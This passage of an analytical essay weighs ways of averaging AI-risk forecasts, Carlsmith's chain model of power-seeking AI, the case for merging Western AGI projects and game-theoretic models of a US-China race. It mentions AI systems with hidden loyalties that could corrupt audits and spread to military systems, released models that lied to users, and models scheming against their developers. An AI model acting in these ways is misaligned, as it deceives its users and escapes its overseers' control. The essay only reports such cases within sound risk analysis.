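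*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the same property gives one unreliable person unlimited influence. A probability can't go below zero, so a careless forecast can pull an arithmetic mean down only so far, but it can pull a geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero. A forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero unless someone else forecasts 100%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* accepts that result as a convention. Other analysts replace 0% with a small number, and the answer then depends on the number they pick.

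Two examples from the discussion of the essay show why neither the arithmetic mean nor the geometric mean can be right every time. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth again says 1 in 10, but this time is right, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

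Knowing whether extreme forecasts reflect better information would help in choosing how to average them. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds worked better than averaging probabilities. In the essay's counterexample, one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about 1 in a million, and another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second forecast is closer to 50%, but it requires remarkable knowledge about the coin.

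Which of these cases AI resembles depends on one's starting assumption. A sceptic who regards the end of humanity as an extraordinary event will think the 20% estimate needs special evidence, while someone who thinks that creating minds more capable than our own is dangerous by default will think the 0.12% estimate needs it.

### Consistency when evidence arrives

Advocates of the geometric mean also point to a property called external Bayesianity. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains this as meaning, roughly, that having each expert update on new evidence before pooling the forecasts gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating.

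Suppose researchers observe something that has an 80% chance of appearing if a misalignment catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Everyone should multiply their odds of catastrophe by four, which moves the worried camp from 20% to 50% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.48%. Pooling the new forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds gives 6.5%, the same result as updating the old pooled forecast of 1.7%. The arithmetic mean of the new forecasts is 25%, but updating the old arithmetic mean of 10% gives 31%.

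This apparently serious flaw in the arithmetic mean arises only if the camps' weights stay fixed, and it disappears if one also gives more weight to the camp that predicted the evidence better. The worried camp would have given the observation a 32% chance and the sceptics 20%. If the camps started with equal weight, the worried camp's weight should therefore rise to 61%. The weighted average of 50% and 0.48% is then 31%, as it should be.

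The geometric mean has its own inconsistency. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three events, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but the geometric mean gives each 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Rescaling the figures makes them total 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two. This is awkward for AI risk because surveys divide up the dangers differently, and the pooled estimate of the total risk may not equal the sum of the pooled estimates for each danger.

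### Past accuracy and expected losses

The geometric mean has the better record on questions that have resolved. In the geopolitics tournament, which had about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions, it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. An analysis of about 850 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus found the same order using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better.

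| Brier score on Metaculus | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the rule for combining them did. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages repeated forecasts by an AI system, found that using log odds did not consistently beat using plain probabilities. As with individual forecasters, a combining rule's good record on short-term questions may not carry over to questions about extinction.

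For decisions there is a direct argument for the arithmetic mean. Let L be the loss from a misalignment catastrophe. A planner who gives each camp a 50% chance of being right expects to lose 0.5 × 20% × L + 0.5 × 0.12% × L, or about 10% of L. The arithmetic mean follows from the planner's beliefs and the break-even rule, with no separate choice about how to average. (It follows only because the loss is proportional to the probability. If two experts put an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, its expected lifespan is 10 years or 1,000, and the average of 505 years corresponds to an annual chance of 0.2%.)

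The planner doesn't have to trust the camps equally. Let w be the chance that the worried camp is right. Misalignment risk is then 20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w), and concentration risk is 4% × w + 2% × (1 − w). Misalignment ranks first if w is above about 11%, and the invented policy is worth having if w is above about 33%.

The geometric mean looks strange when expressed as the chance that the worried camp is right. A planner would get its 1.7% for misalignment by giving that camp an 8% chance of being right, and its 2.8% for concentration by giving it a 42% chance. The formula gives the same people less weight on misalignment only because the forecasts there are further apart, whether or not there is good reason to trust them less on that subject. For ranking risks and choosing policies, a weighted arithmetic mean with openly stated weights seems better.

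### Multiplying uncertain steps

The choice of average matters even within a single risk when the estimate comes from a chain of uncertain steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically and carry out their plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
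3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the overall risk. Carlsmith's figures came to about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

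In 2022 a health economist examined what happens to such a chain when people are very unsure about the steps. He assumed that advanced AI is built, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step excluding AI deliberately told to kill everyone, to limit the result to AI out of human control. Forty-two readers of online forums where AI risk is often discussed then gave a probability for each step. A simulation picked one of their answers at random for each step, multiplied the picked answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

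The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, the median was just under 3%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. The risk was 50% or more in about one run in twenty. The economist concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

A chain of two steps shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose each step has a probability of either 3% or 33%, with equal chances. The product is 0.09% in a quarter of cases, 0.99% in half of them and 10.9% in the remaining quarter. The risk is below 1% in three cases out of four, yet the mean is 3.2%. One low probability is enough to make the product small, because the other can't exceed 100%.

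The mean of 3.2% is 18% times 18%, the product of the average probabilities for the two steps. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore doesn't lower the mean. A commenter pointed out that this should also hold for the survey. When the economist multiplied the six arithmetic means, he got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation. The low headline figure of 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

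### Objections to the chain model

Picking each step's answer from a random respondent assumes that a person's answers are unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several of the 10% answers. If the two people disagree because one is generally more optimistic about AI, most of those mixtures describe a view that nobody holds.

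The economist replied that the correlations in his survey were modest, but they affect the result. He recalculated it with each person's answers kept together:

| Estimated risk from the survey | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All four of these figures come from the same survey, but the highest is more than ten times the lowest. The low figures depend heavily on a few extreme answers. Dropping the top and bottom 10% of answers for each step raised the geometric mean of the mixed results from 1.6% to about 7%.

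Other critics object to the chain itself because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. For example, some people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. A chain can also list the steps needed for survival instead of catastrophe. If survival required six things to go right and each had a 60% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 95%, and uncertainty about the steps would produce many high-risk worlds instead of many low-risk ones. The economist answered that critics who see the problem this way should publish their own model. That is a fair request, but until they do, the bunching at low risk may reflect Carlsmith's choice of structure as much as anything about AI.

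A final objection is that someone who has to act needs the arithmetic mean. For example, you might be offered a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and costs you $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would estimate your chance at about 9% and turn the bet down.

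The economist agreed that a single number doesn't show the spread, and thought the spread was the more important finding because a government might want different policies for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. Knowing the spread is useful if the government can find out which world it is in before it acts. Otherwise it must choose one policy for both, and the mean determines the expected loss. With concentration risk at 4%, the invented policy needs a misalignment risk above 10%. Only one of the survey's four figures, 17.3%, is high enough.

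## One Western AI project instead of several

Merging the leading Western AI companies' work into one government-backed project would probably lower some risks and raise another, which makes it a good case for applying the break-even rule. The idea has prominent backers. In November 2024, a "Manhattan Project-like program" was the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress, according to the news site MeriTalk. The aim would be to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had called for a national AGI project earlier that year.

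Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed centralizing Western AGI development in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They define centralizing as either merging all the existing projects or closing all but the leader, and they use "Western" to mean mostly American. Only one project would do pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Several companies working under strict common rules would not count as centralized. Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", but they call this very uncertain.

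### Four effects of a merger

Competing companies have a reason to move quickly and neglect safety. A merger would remove much of that reason, so racing within the West should decrease. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but doubt that it would decrease much, because regulators could restrain separate companies and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

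The evidence for this "race to the top" is thin. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* had seen companies share very little safety research that applied to their products. The commenter later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against his view, but only slightly, since he did not expect a typical government project to do much better. Regulation was not a safe assumption either, since Axios (2025) reported that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much.

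A merger could either increase or decrease racing with China. A country that is far ahead can afford to slow down as AI passes from human-level to superhuman ability, when safety work is especially valuable. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also lose time to bureaucracy and miss ideas that competing companies would have found. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to pause. Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would intensify the race.

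The effect on security is also ambiguous. Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and China might start trying to steal from it sooner. If the project grew large enough, it could also give thieves more ways in, as in one author's hypothetical example of a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each.

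A reader used invented numbers to argue that several projects would still be less safe. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the single project's weights, but only a 33% chance at each of three companies because the thief has to divide the effort. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance at each company would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. The authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough for the danger, and that the US government could probably provide very strong security to between two and five projects. But they think a merger would make theft harder for terrorists and other weak attackers, so it could reduce misuse risk even if it did not stop China.

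Merging the Western AI projects would clearly concentrate power, though nobody knows by how much. The merged project would have more resources than any one company, and no Western rival would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, since companies sell their best models partly to keep up with competitors. The project would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can more easily be deeply involved in one project than in five.

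A merger would also make it harder to detect the secret loyalties that Forethought describes in its report on AI-enabled coups. Outside auditors would know far less than the project about how to find them, and the project's own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might share those loyalties. If there were several developers of similar ability, the armed forces could use one company's systems to monitor another's, whereas a single supplier could spread the same hidden loyalty to every military system. The project's leaders might also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack into military equipment or design weapons.

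How much a merger would increase the concentration of power depends on how concentrated power would become without one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings three years' worth of progress. If that happened, a company that started four months ahead of its rivals could gain a huge advantage, and having several companies would offer less protection.

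### How the authors reach "probably net bad"

Hadshar and Davidson do not think a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much. They expect China to speed up, and they think regulation could deal with most of the racing between Western companies. They also think the government could secure several projects well enough. They therefore see only small benefits from a merger, which would also create an extreme concentration of power, and they have seen no adequate safeguards for that.

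They list several ways they could be wrong. Good security might be possible only for a single project, or regulation of separate companies might fail. China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead and reduce racing. The risks of AI takeover and of dangerous technology spreading might also outweigh the risk from concentrated power. They doubt this, but acknowledge that they have not modelled it and that their probability of catastrophe from misalignment, under 10%, is lower than many people's.

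They are more confident that the quality of projects matters more than their number. A single project could be accountable or an unchecked monopoly, and separate companies could have good or bad rules.

### The case for a single project

In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each additional project means more draws. The reader believes that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if aligned systems already existed. If that is right, there should be as few draws as possible.

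If each project has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system and the chances are independent, three projects have a 14% chance of building at least one. Merging them into one project would cut that risk by about 65%. But if one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, catastrophe would require all three projects to fail, which has a probability of about 0.01%, and a merger would raise the risk to 5%. If the projects use similar methods and succeed or fail together, their number makes no difference.

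Davidson leaned towards the more optimistic assumption for the next few years, because a single responsible company might change how every other company behaves by sharing an alignment method or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems. He thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. After further conversations made him more worried about racing, he said two projects were probably better than either one or six.

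A single project would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. If its researchers saw signs that a model was scheming against them, they could investigate without falling behind a Western competitor.

Some readers expected a merger to slow AI progress considerably, and one thought Hadshar and Davidson had overlooked this benefit. That reader cited nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after research moved from many small projects to a few large machines. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. Hadshar and Davidson had counted a slowdown as a possible drawback, because it would reduce the lead over China. Whether a slowdown helps or hurts depends on whether the extra time is used for safety work or lets a rival catch up.

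The argument that fewer projects mean fewer chances of building misaligned AI supports a cautious project whose leaders are willing to stop. The commission wanted a race, and its recommendations to Congress did not mention AI safety or alignment. A project that followed those recommendations might reduce misalignment risk very little.

### A break-even calculation

One reader objected that the authors' conclusion seemed to depend entirely on a low probability of AI takeover, because if AI systems end up in control, it hardly matters which humans had been in charge of them. The authors replied that a merger might still be a mistake even if takeover is much more likely, because it could intensify the race with China. They added that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

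A hypothetical calculation can show how far each side is right. Suppose the three catastrophes are equally bad, and a merger cuts misalignment risk by a tenth and misuse risk by a fifth but raises concentration risk by half.

| Risk | Several projects | One project | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 9% | −1.0 |
| Misuse | 2% | 1.6% | −0.4 |
| Concentration | 5% | 7.5% | +2.5 |

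The merger removes 1.4 points of risk and adds 2.5, so it is a bad idea on these numbers. Let M be misalignment risk in percentage points. The two sides are equal when

0.1 × M + 0.4 = 2.5

which gives M = 21%. The authors' own estimate of under 10% is well below this, and the 20% from the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group is just below it. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 25%, which would be enough to favour a merger, although their question also counted human takeovers. On these effect sizes, the reader is right that a high enough probability of AI takeover would reverse the conclusion.

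But if the merger cut misalignment risk by 30%, it would remove 3.4 percentage points of risk in total and be worthwhile at the original 10% estimate of misalignment risk. Tripling that estimate instead would have the same effect. The table gives the break-even misalignment risk for different effect sizes, with the misuse figures unchanged.

| Rise in concentration risk | Misalignment cut by 5% | Cut by 10% | Cut by 20% | Cut by 30% |
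|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 30% | 22% | 11% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 42% | 21% | 10.5% | 7% |
| 100% | 92% | 46% | 23% | 15% |

Each of these effect sizes seems defensible, yet the break-even point ranges from 2% to 92%. Someone who puts misalignment risk at 10% could therefore support or oppose a merger without changing that estimate. For a confirmed sceptic who puts misalignment risk at 0.12%, even a merger that removed that risk entirely would save only 0.52 points once misuse is included, less than the 2.5 points it would add.

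Hardly anyone has asked experts for these effect sizes, and the Delphi study's question about unspecified mitigations does not provide them. Asking experts how much a merger would change each of the three risks might be more useful for this decision than another estimate of P(doom).

The reply about China is also a claim about effect size. If a merger worsened the race so much that misalignment risk rose, even a very high probability of AI takeover could not justify the merger on misalignment grounds. A higher probability would instead strengthen the case for keeping the companies separate. Several readers thought a project launched under President Trump would probably raise misalignment risk, because they expected him to appoint someone who did not take the danger seriously.

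The reader's other point, that human power struggles stop mattering after an AI takeover, makes little difference. If misuse and power concentration count only in futures without a takeover, the break-even point falls from 21% to about 19%.

Severity matters more. At the original probabilities, the merger becomes worthwhile if concentration of power is less than 0.56 times as bad as the other two catastrophes. If it is twice as bad as they are, the break-even misalignment risk rises to 46%. Doubling the probability of concentration has the same effect, and Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup in the United States is twice the figure used here. He gives an AI takeover about the same probability and would oppose the merger even if it cut misalignment risk by 30%.

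A merger adds less risk if one company would have dominated anyway. If that would happen in two cases out of five, and the merger added no risk in those cases, the average increase would be 1.5 points instead of 2.5. The break-even misalignment risk would fall to 11%.

### Checks and balances inside the project

Good design could also limit the increase in concentration risk. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and barring the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. In its coup report, Forethought recommends oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries, and suggests that senior appointments might require the legislature's approval.

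A more radical design would limit the central project to pre-training and safety testing. More than five private companies would then turn its models into products. There would be no Western race to train ever larger models, and the central project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits to gain political influence.

If such measures held the rise in concentration risk to 20%, the merger would break even at a misalignment risk of 6%, so it would be worthwhile at 10%. But the measures might also add risk, since giving more companies access to the models creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. If that cancelled the whole reduction in misuse risk, the break-even point would return to 10%.

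The harder problem is whether the measures would last. Competing companies share their products because they need customers, whereas a single project would do so only because a policy required it, and a later government could change the policy. Suppose concentration risk rises by 20% if the checks hold and by 100% if the project's leaders remove them. If misalignment risk is 10% and the merger cuts it by 10%, the merger is justified only if concentration risk rises by at most 28% on average. The checks would then need at least a 90% chance of holding, which would be hard to achieve when they must restrain people with the most powerful technology in the world.

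### Proposals in 2026

The US government became more involved with AI companies in 2026 without merging them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic early in the year over military uses of AI. In the autumn, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority or budget. One of its leaders, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories, but its purpose is to use AI for science.

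Other proposals would change who owns the companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail financially. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to nationalize them without waiting for them to fail, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

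Both state control and the wartime model have critics. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* treats proposals for state control as the latest of the calls for central control that accompany every major technological revolution. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

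Hadshar and Davidson reject the argument that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government can also get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships.

Unlike a merger, public ownership of several companies would not end the race between them unless the new owner ordered them to slow down. In the calculation, the reduction in misalignment risk comes mainly from ending that race. Public ownership could still raise concentration risk by giving one administration influence over every leading developer. If it raised that risk by even a tenth, which is half a percentage point here, and reduced neither of the others, it would do net harm on these three risks. Its supporters would then have to justify it by other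 benefits, such as giving the public a share of the profits.

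## An international project or a race with China

Hadshar and Davidson doubted the case for merging the Western companies partly because China might respond by racing harder. A joint project that included China would avoid that problem, provided China agreed to join. In 2024 a writer on online forums about AI risk used a simulation to estimate the minimum probability of agreement at which the United States should seek a joint project instead of racing. Few such break-even figures have been published, and the writer included the code for this one, so readers can see which inputs produce the answer.

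### The model and its inputs

The author compared three American policies. The US can race China to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It can cede the race by stopping work on such systems, while continuing safety research and sharing the results. Or it can stop building and try to persuade China and other countries to join a single multinational project. If persuasion fails, China builds the AI alone, just as if the US had ceded.

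Each outcome has a probability of existential catastrophe and a value if humanity avoids one. Extinction is worth 0, and a good outcome under the joint project is worth 1. The expected value of each outcome is the chance of survival times the value of survival.

| Outcome | Catastrophe risk | Value of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
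| China builds AI without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The author estimated a higher risk for China than for the US because the alignment problem seemed to get less attention in China, and lowered the estimate for a scenario in which China doesn't have to hurry.

The numbers in the table are averages over 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew each input at random from a range the author specified. Racing averaged 0.754 and ceding 0.722. Seeking a joint project averaged 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The author, who had expected racing to lose, concluded that it beats ceding, and that a joint project is worth seeking at a 20% chance of success but not at 10%.

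The exact break-even point follows from the averages. Let q be the chance that the other countries agree. Seeking the project is worth q × 0.98 + (1 − q) × 0.7217, and racing is worth 0.7544. The two are equal when

q = (0.7544 − 0.7217) / (0.98 − 0.7217) = 0.127

or about 13%. The top of the fraction is what the US loses by ceding instead of racing. The bottom is what the world gains if a joint project replaces a China that builds alone. The author wrote the analysis as a dialogue, in which the character who favours racing finds a 10% chance of agreement plausible and a 20% chance too high to believe. The break-even point lies between the two, so on these inputs a small disagreement about diplomacy is enough to change the policy.

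### How often the US wins

Racing is worth 0.855 if the US wins and 0.640 if China does, so the average of 0.754 implies that the US wins only about 53% of the races. That is surprisingly low, given that the author considered the US a year ahead.

It happens because the simulation draws the two countries' dates separately, from ranges that span decades. In one draw, China might build advanced AI in 2036 and the US in 2060, as if the problem were easy for China and hard for the US. But both countries face the same technical problem, so if it is hard for one, it is probably hard for the other. The author acknowledged this flaw. A reader suggested drawing a date for the US and adding a delay for China that averages one year, with a standard deviation of one year. The US would then win 84% of the time.

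The author later reported that linking the two dates made no perceptible difference to the results. That is surprising, because a win rate of 84% should raise the value of racing to 0.82. Perhaps the revised version still gave China a nearly even chance of winning.

Estimates of the American lead vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the nearest Chinese company around six months behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has about ten times China's computing power and treats this as a lead of one to two years. The table applies the reader's method to each lead.

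| American lead | US wins | Value of racing | Break-even chance of a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 53% | 0.754 | 13% |
| Six months | 69% | 0.789 | 26% |
| One year | 84% | 0.821 | 38% |
| Two years | 98% | 0.850 | 50% |

At a round 90%, racing is worth 0.834 and the break-even point is about 43%, so the original 13% is much too low for anyone who accepts the other inputs and thinks the US is clearly ahead.

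However, a large lead also makes racing at full speed less necessary. Another reader argued that a country far ahead should use its lead to reduce risk, and the author agreed that a wider gap could change the answer. If the US is two years ahead and spends one of those years on safety, its chance of winning falls from 98% to 84%. On the model's values, the delay is still worthwhile if it cuts the American risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 6%.

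### Which catastrophe risks matter

Racing also loses its advantage if the US is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the author assumed. Let x be that risk. With the original win rate, racing and ceding are equal when

0.53 × 0.95 × (1 − x) + 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.722

which gives x = 16%. Above that, even a very small chance of a joint project makes seeking one better than racing. If the US wins 90% of the time, the figure is 23%.

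Published estimates fall on both sides of these values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on expert surveys. Using 15% instead of 10% for the US lowers the break-even chance of a joint project from 13% to about 3%. This changes only the American figure, though, and someone who thinks alignment is hard would probably raise all four risks.

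The estimated risk from a China that isn't racing matters just as much. One commenter thought it should be lower than the estimate for an American winner, because racing is so bad for safety. At the original win rate, ceding matches racing if that risk is 11% instead of 15%. If the US wins 90% of races, the risk would have to be below 2%, which is no higher than the risk from the joint project.

There are plausible reasons to expect either more or less caution from China, but they don't support a precise percentage. A writer in 2026 argued that a ruling party preoccupied with keeping power has its own motive to prevent AI that nobody can control. The same writer worried that officials under pressure to win might hide warning signs, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl.

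Another reader accused the author of assuming the conclusion by claiming that extra effort does little to solve alignment. The author replied that effort does reduce risk in the model, since the joint project cuts it from 10% to 2%. That is accurate, but nobody has measured how much safer a joint project would be. If the joint project's risk were also 10%, the break-even chance would rise to 18% at the original win rate and to 63% if the US usually wins.

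### The value of a China-led future

The value the author assigned to a China-led future has an even greater effect. The author set it at 0.80 after a race and 0.85 without one, reasoning that ordinary life in China is tolerable and that almost any government would do poorly at shaping the long-term future. The table shows the break-even chance of a joint project for other values.

| Value of a China-led future | US wins 53% | US wins 90% |
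|---|---|---|
| Same as a US-led future (0.95) | 2% | 22% |
| Author's values (0.80 and 0.85) | 13% | 43% |
| Half the author's values | 39% | 71% |
| As bad as extinction (0) | 46% | 79% |

Two people who agree about every probability in the model could therefore disagree about whether to seek a joint project. If the US usually wins the race, someone who sees no difference between the two governments would seek a joint project at a one-in-four chance of success. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction would need a chance of about four in five.

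The author also thought there was a 35% chance that the people controlling an American system would ignore the public and keep power for themselves, yet valued a US-led future at 0.95. If the other American futures are worth 1, these numbers imply that such a takeover would lose only about 14% of the future's value. Someone who thinks it would lose half should value a US-led future at about 0.83. At the original win rate, racing would then be worse than ceding, unless that person also lowered the value of a China-led future.

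### Negotiating without giving up the race

An advocate of an international project objected that seeking a treaty does not require the US to stop first. Stopping first might make a treaty less likely, since China would have little reason to sign if it knew the US would not compete. The author accepted the point and said the analysis was aimed at people who want the US to stop on its own.

This objection changes the answer more than any of the disputed probabilities do. If the US keeps building during the talks, it can still race if they fail. The attempt is then worth q × 0.98 + (1 − q) × 0.754, which is more than 0.754 whenever q is above zero. The break-even chance therefore falls from 13% to zero if the talks themselves do no harm. But failed talks could use up part of the American lead. If that cut the chance of winning from 90% to 80%, the break-even chance would again be about 13%.

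The model also assumes that China is certain to build the AI first if the US holds back. A reader who had built a similar model pointed out that each country speeds up when the other does, so China might slow down if the US did. In that reader's model, racing was harmful unless the inputs were contorted. The author agreed that there should be intermediate options, such as the US slowing down but keeping a better than even chance of winning.

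A sceptic thought the exercise was futile because so many of its inputs were guesses, and suggested ranking the outcomes from best to worst instead. The author replied that nobody can decide what to do from a ranking without probabilities. That is right, because two people with the same ranking could need very different chances of success before seeking a treaty. The sceptic's complaint about false precision is also fair, since racing beat ceding by only 0.03 and plausible changes to several inputs reverse the order.

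### When restraint is in a country's own interest

Whether China would agree depends partly on what it expects from racing. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. If they are right, a treaty is hard to sustain because each side gains by breaking it.

The description is correct only if the risk of catastrophe is low enough. A forum post from 2026 gives a simple test. Let p be the probability that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe, G the gain from winning safely and D the loss from catastrophe. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − p) × G − p × D compared with nobody building. That is negative when

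p > G / (G + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should want to hold back along with its rival once the probability of catastrophe, p, exceeds 10%. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the threshold is 50%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma, because both sides would choose restraint if each could be sure the other would too.

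Roussel and colleagues add unequal abilities and the value of coming second. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to make development as safe as possible, and one of them eventually wins in any case. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. When the rival pauses, pausing is the better response if

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

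Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, P is the state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and B is the speed advantage from racing. Suppose two equal states (P = 0.5) are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with a 15% risk from racing (s = 0.85), and B is 1.5, as in the paper's example with little technical uncertainty. Mutual restraint is then stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Mutual racing is also stable until a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, so the outcome depends on trust between these thresholds.

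With a 5% risk from racing, the first figure rises from 1.6 to 2.9. But disagreement about the probability matters little if catastrophe means extinction and leaders consider extinction ten times as bad as winning is good. In that case, they should want mutual restraint at either level of risk.

In this model, a state with an 80% chance of winning would pause alongside its rival almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. The weaker state would pause only if a catastrophe were at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe win is good, because neglecting safety is its best chance of catching up. The model therefore predicts that the US, as the leader, would find an agreement easier to keep than China would.

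*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, concludes more cautiously that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the first mover's advantage, but that countries may still race. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that risks which accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

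All of these results depend on leaders' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Most of their examples are from 2023 and 2024, and they accept that competition still dominates.

### Proposals for a project or a halt

Some recent proposals for an international project would not include China as a founder. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) recommends a coalition of democracies founded by the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, several of which are essential to making advanced chips. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite communications system. Forethought's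 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for this model on the grounds that AGI, unlike the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, will probably have mainly commercial uses.

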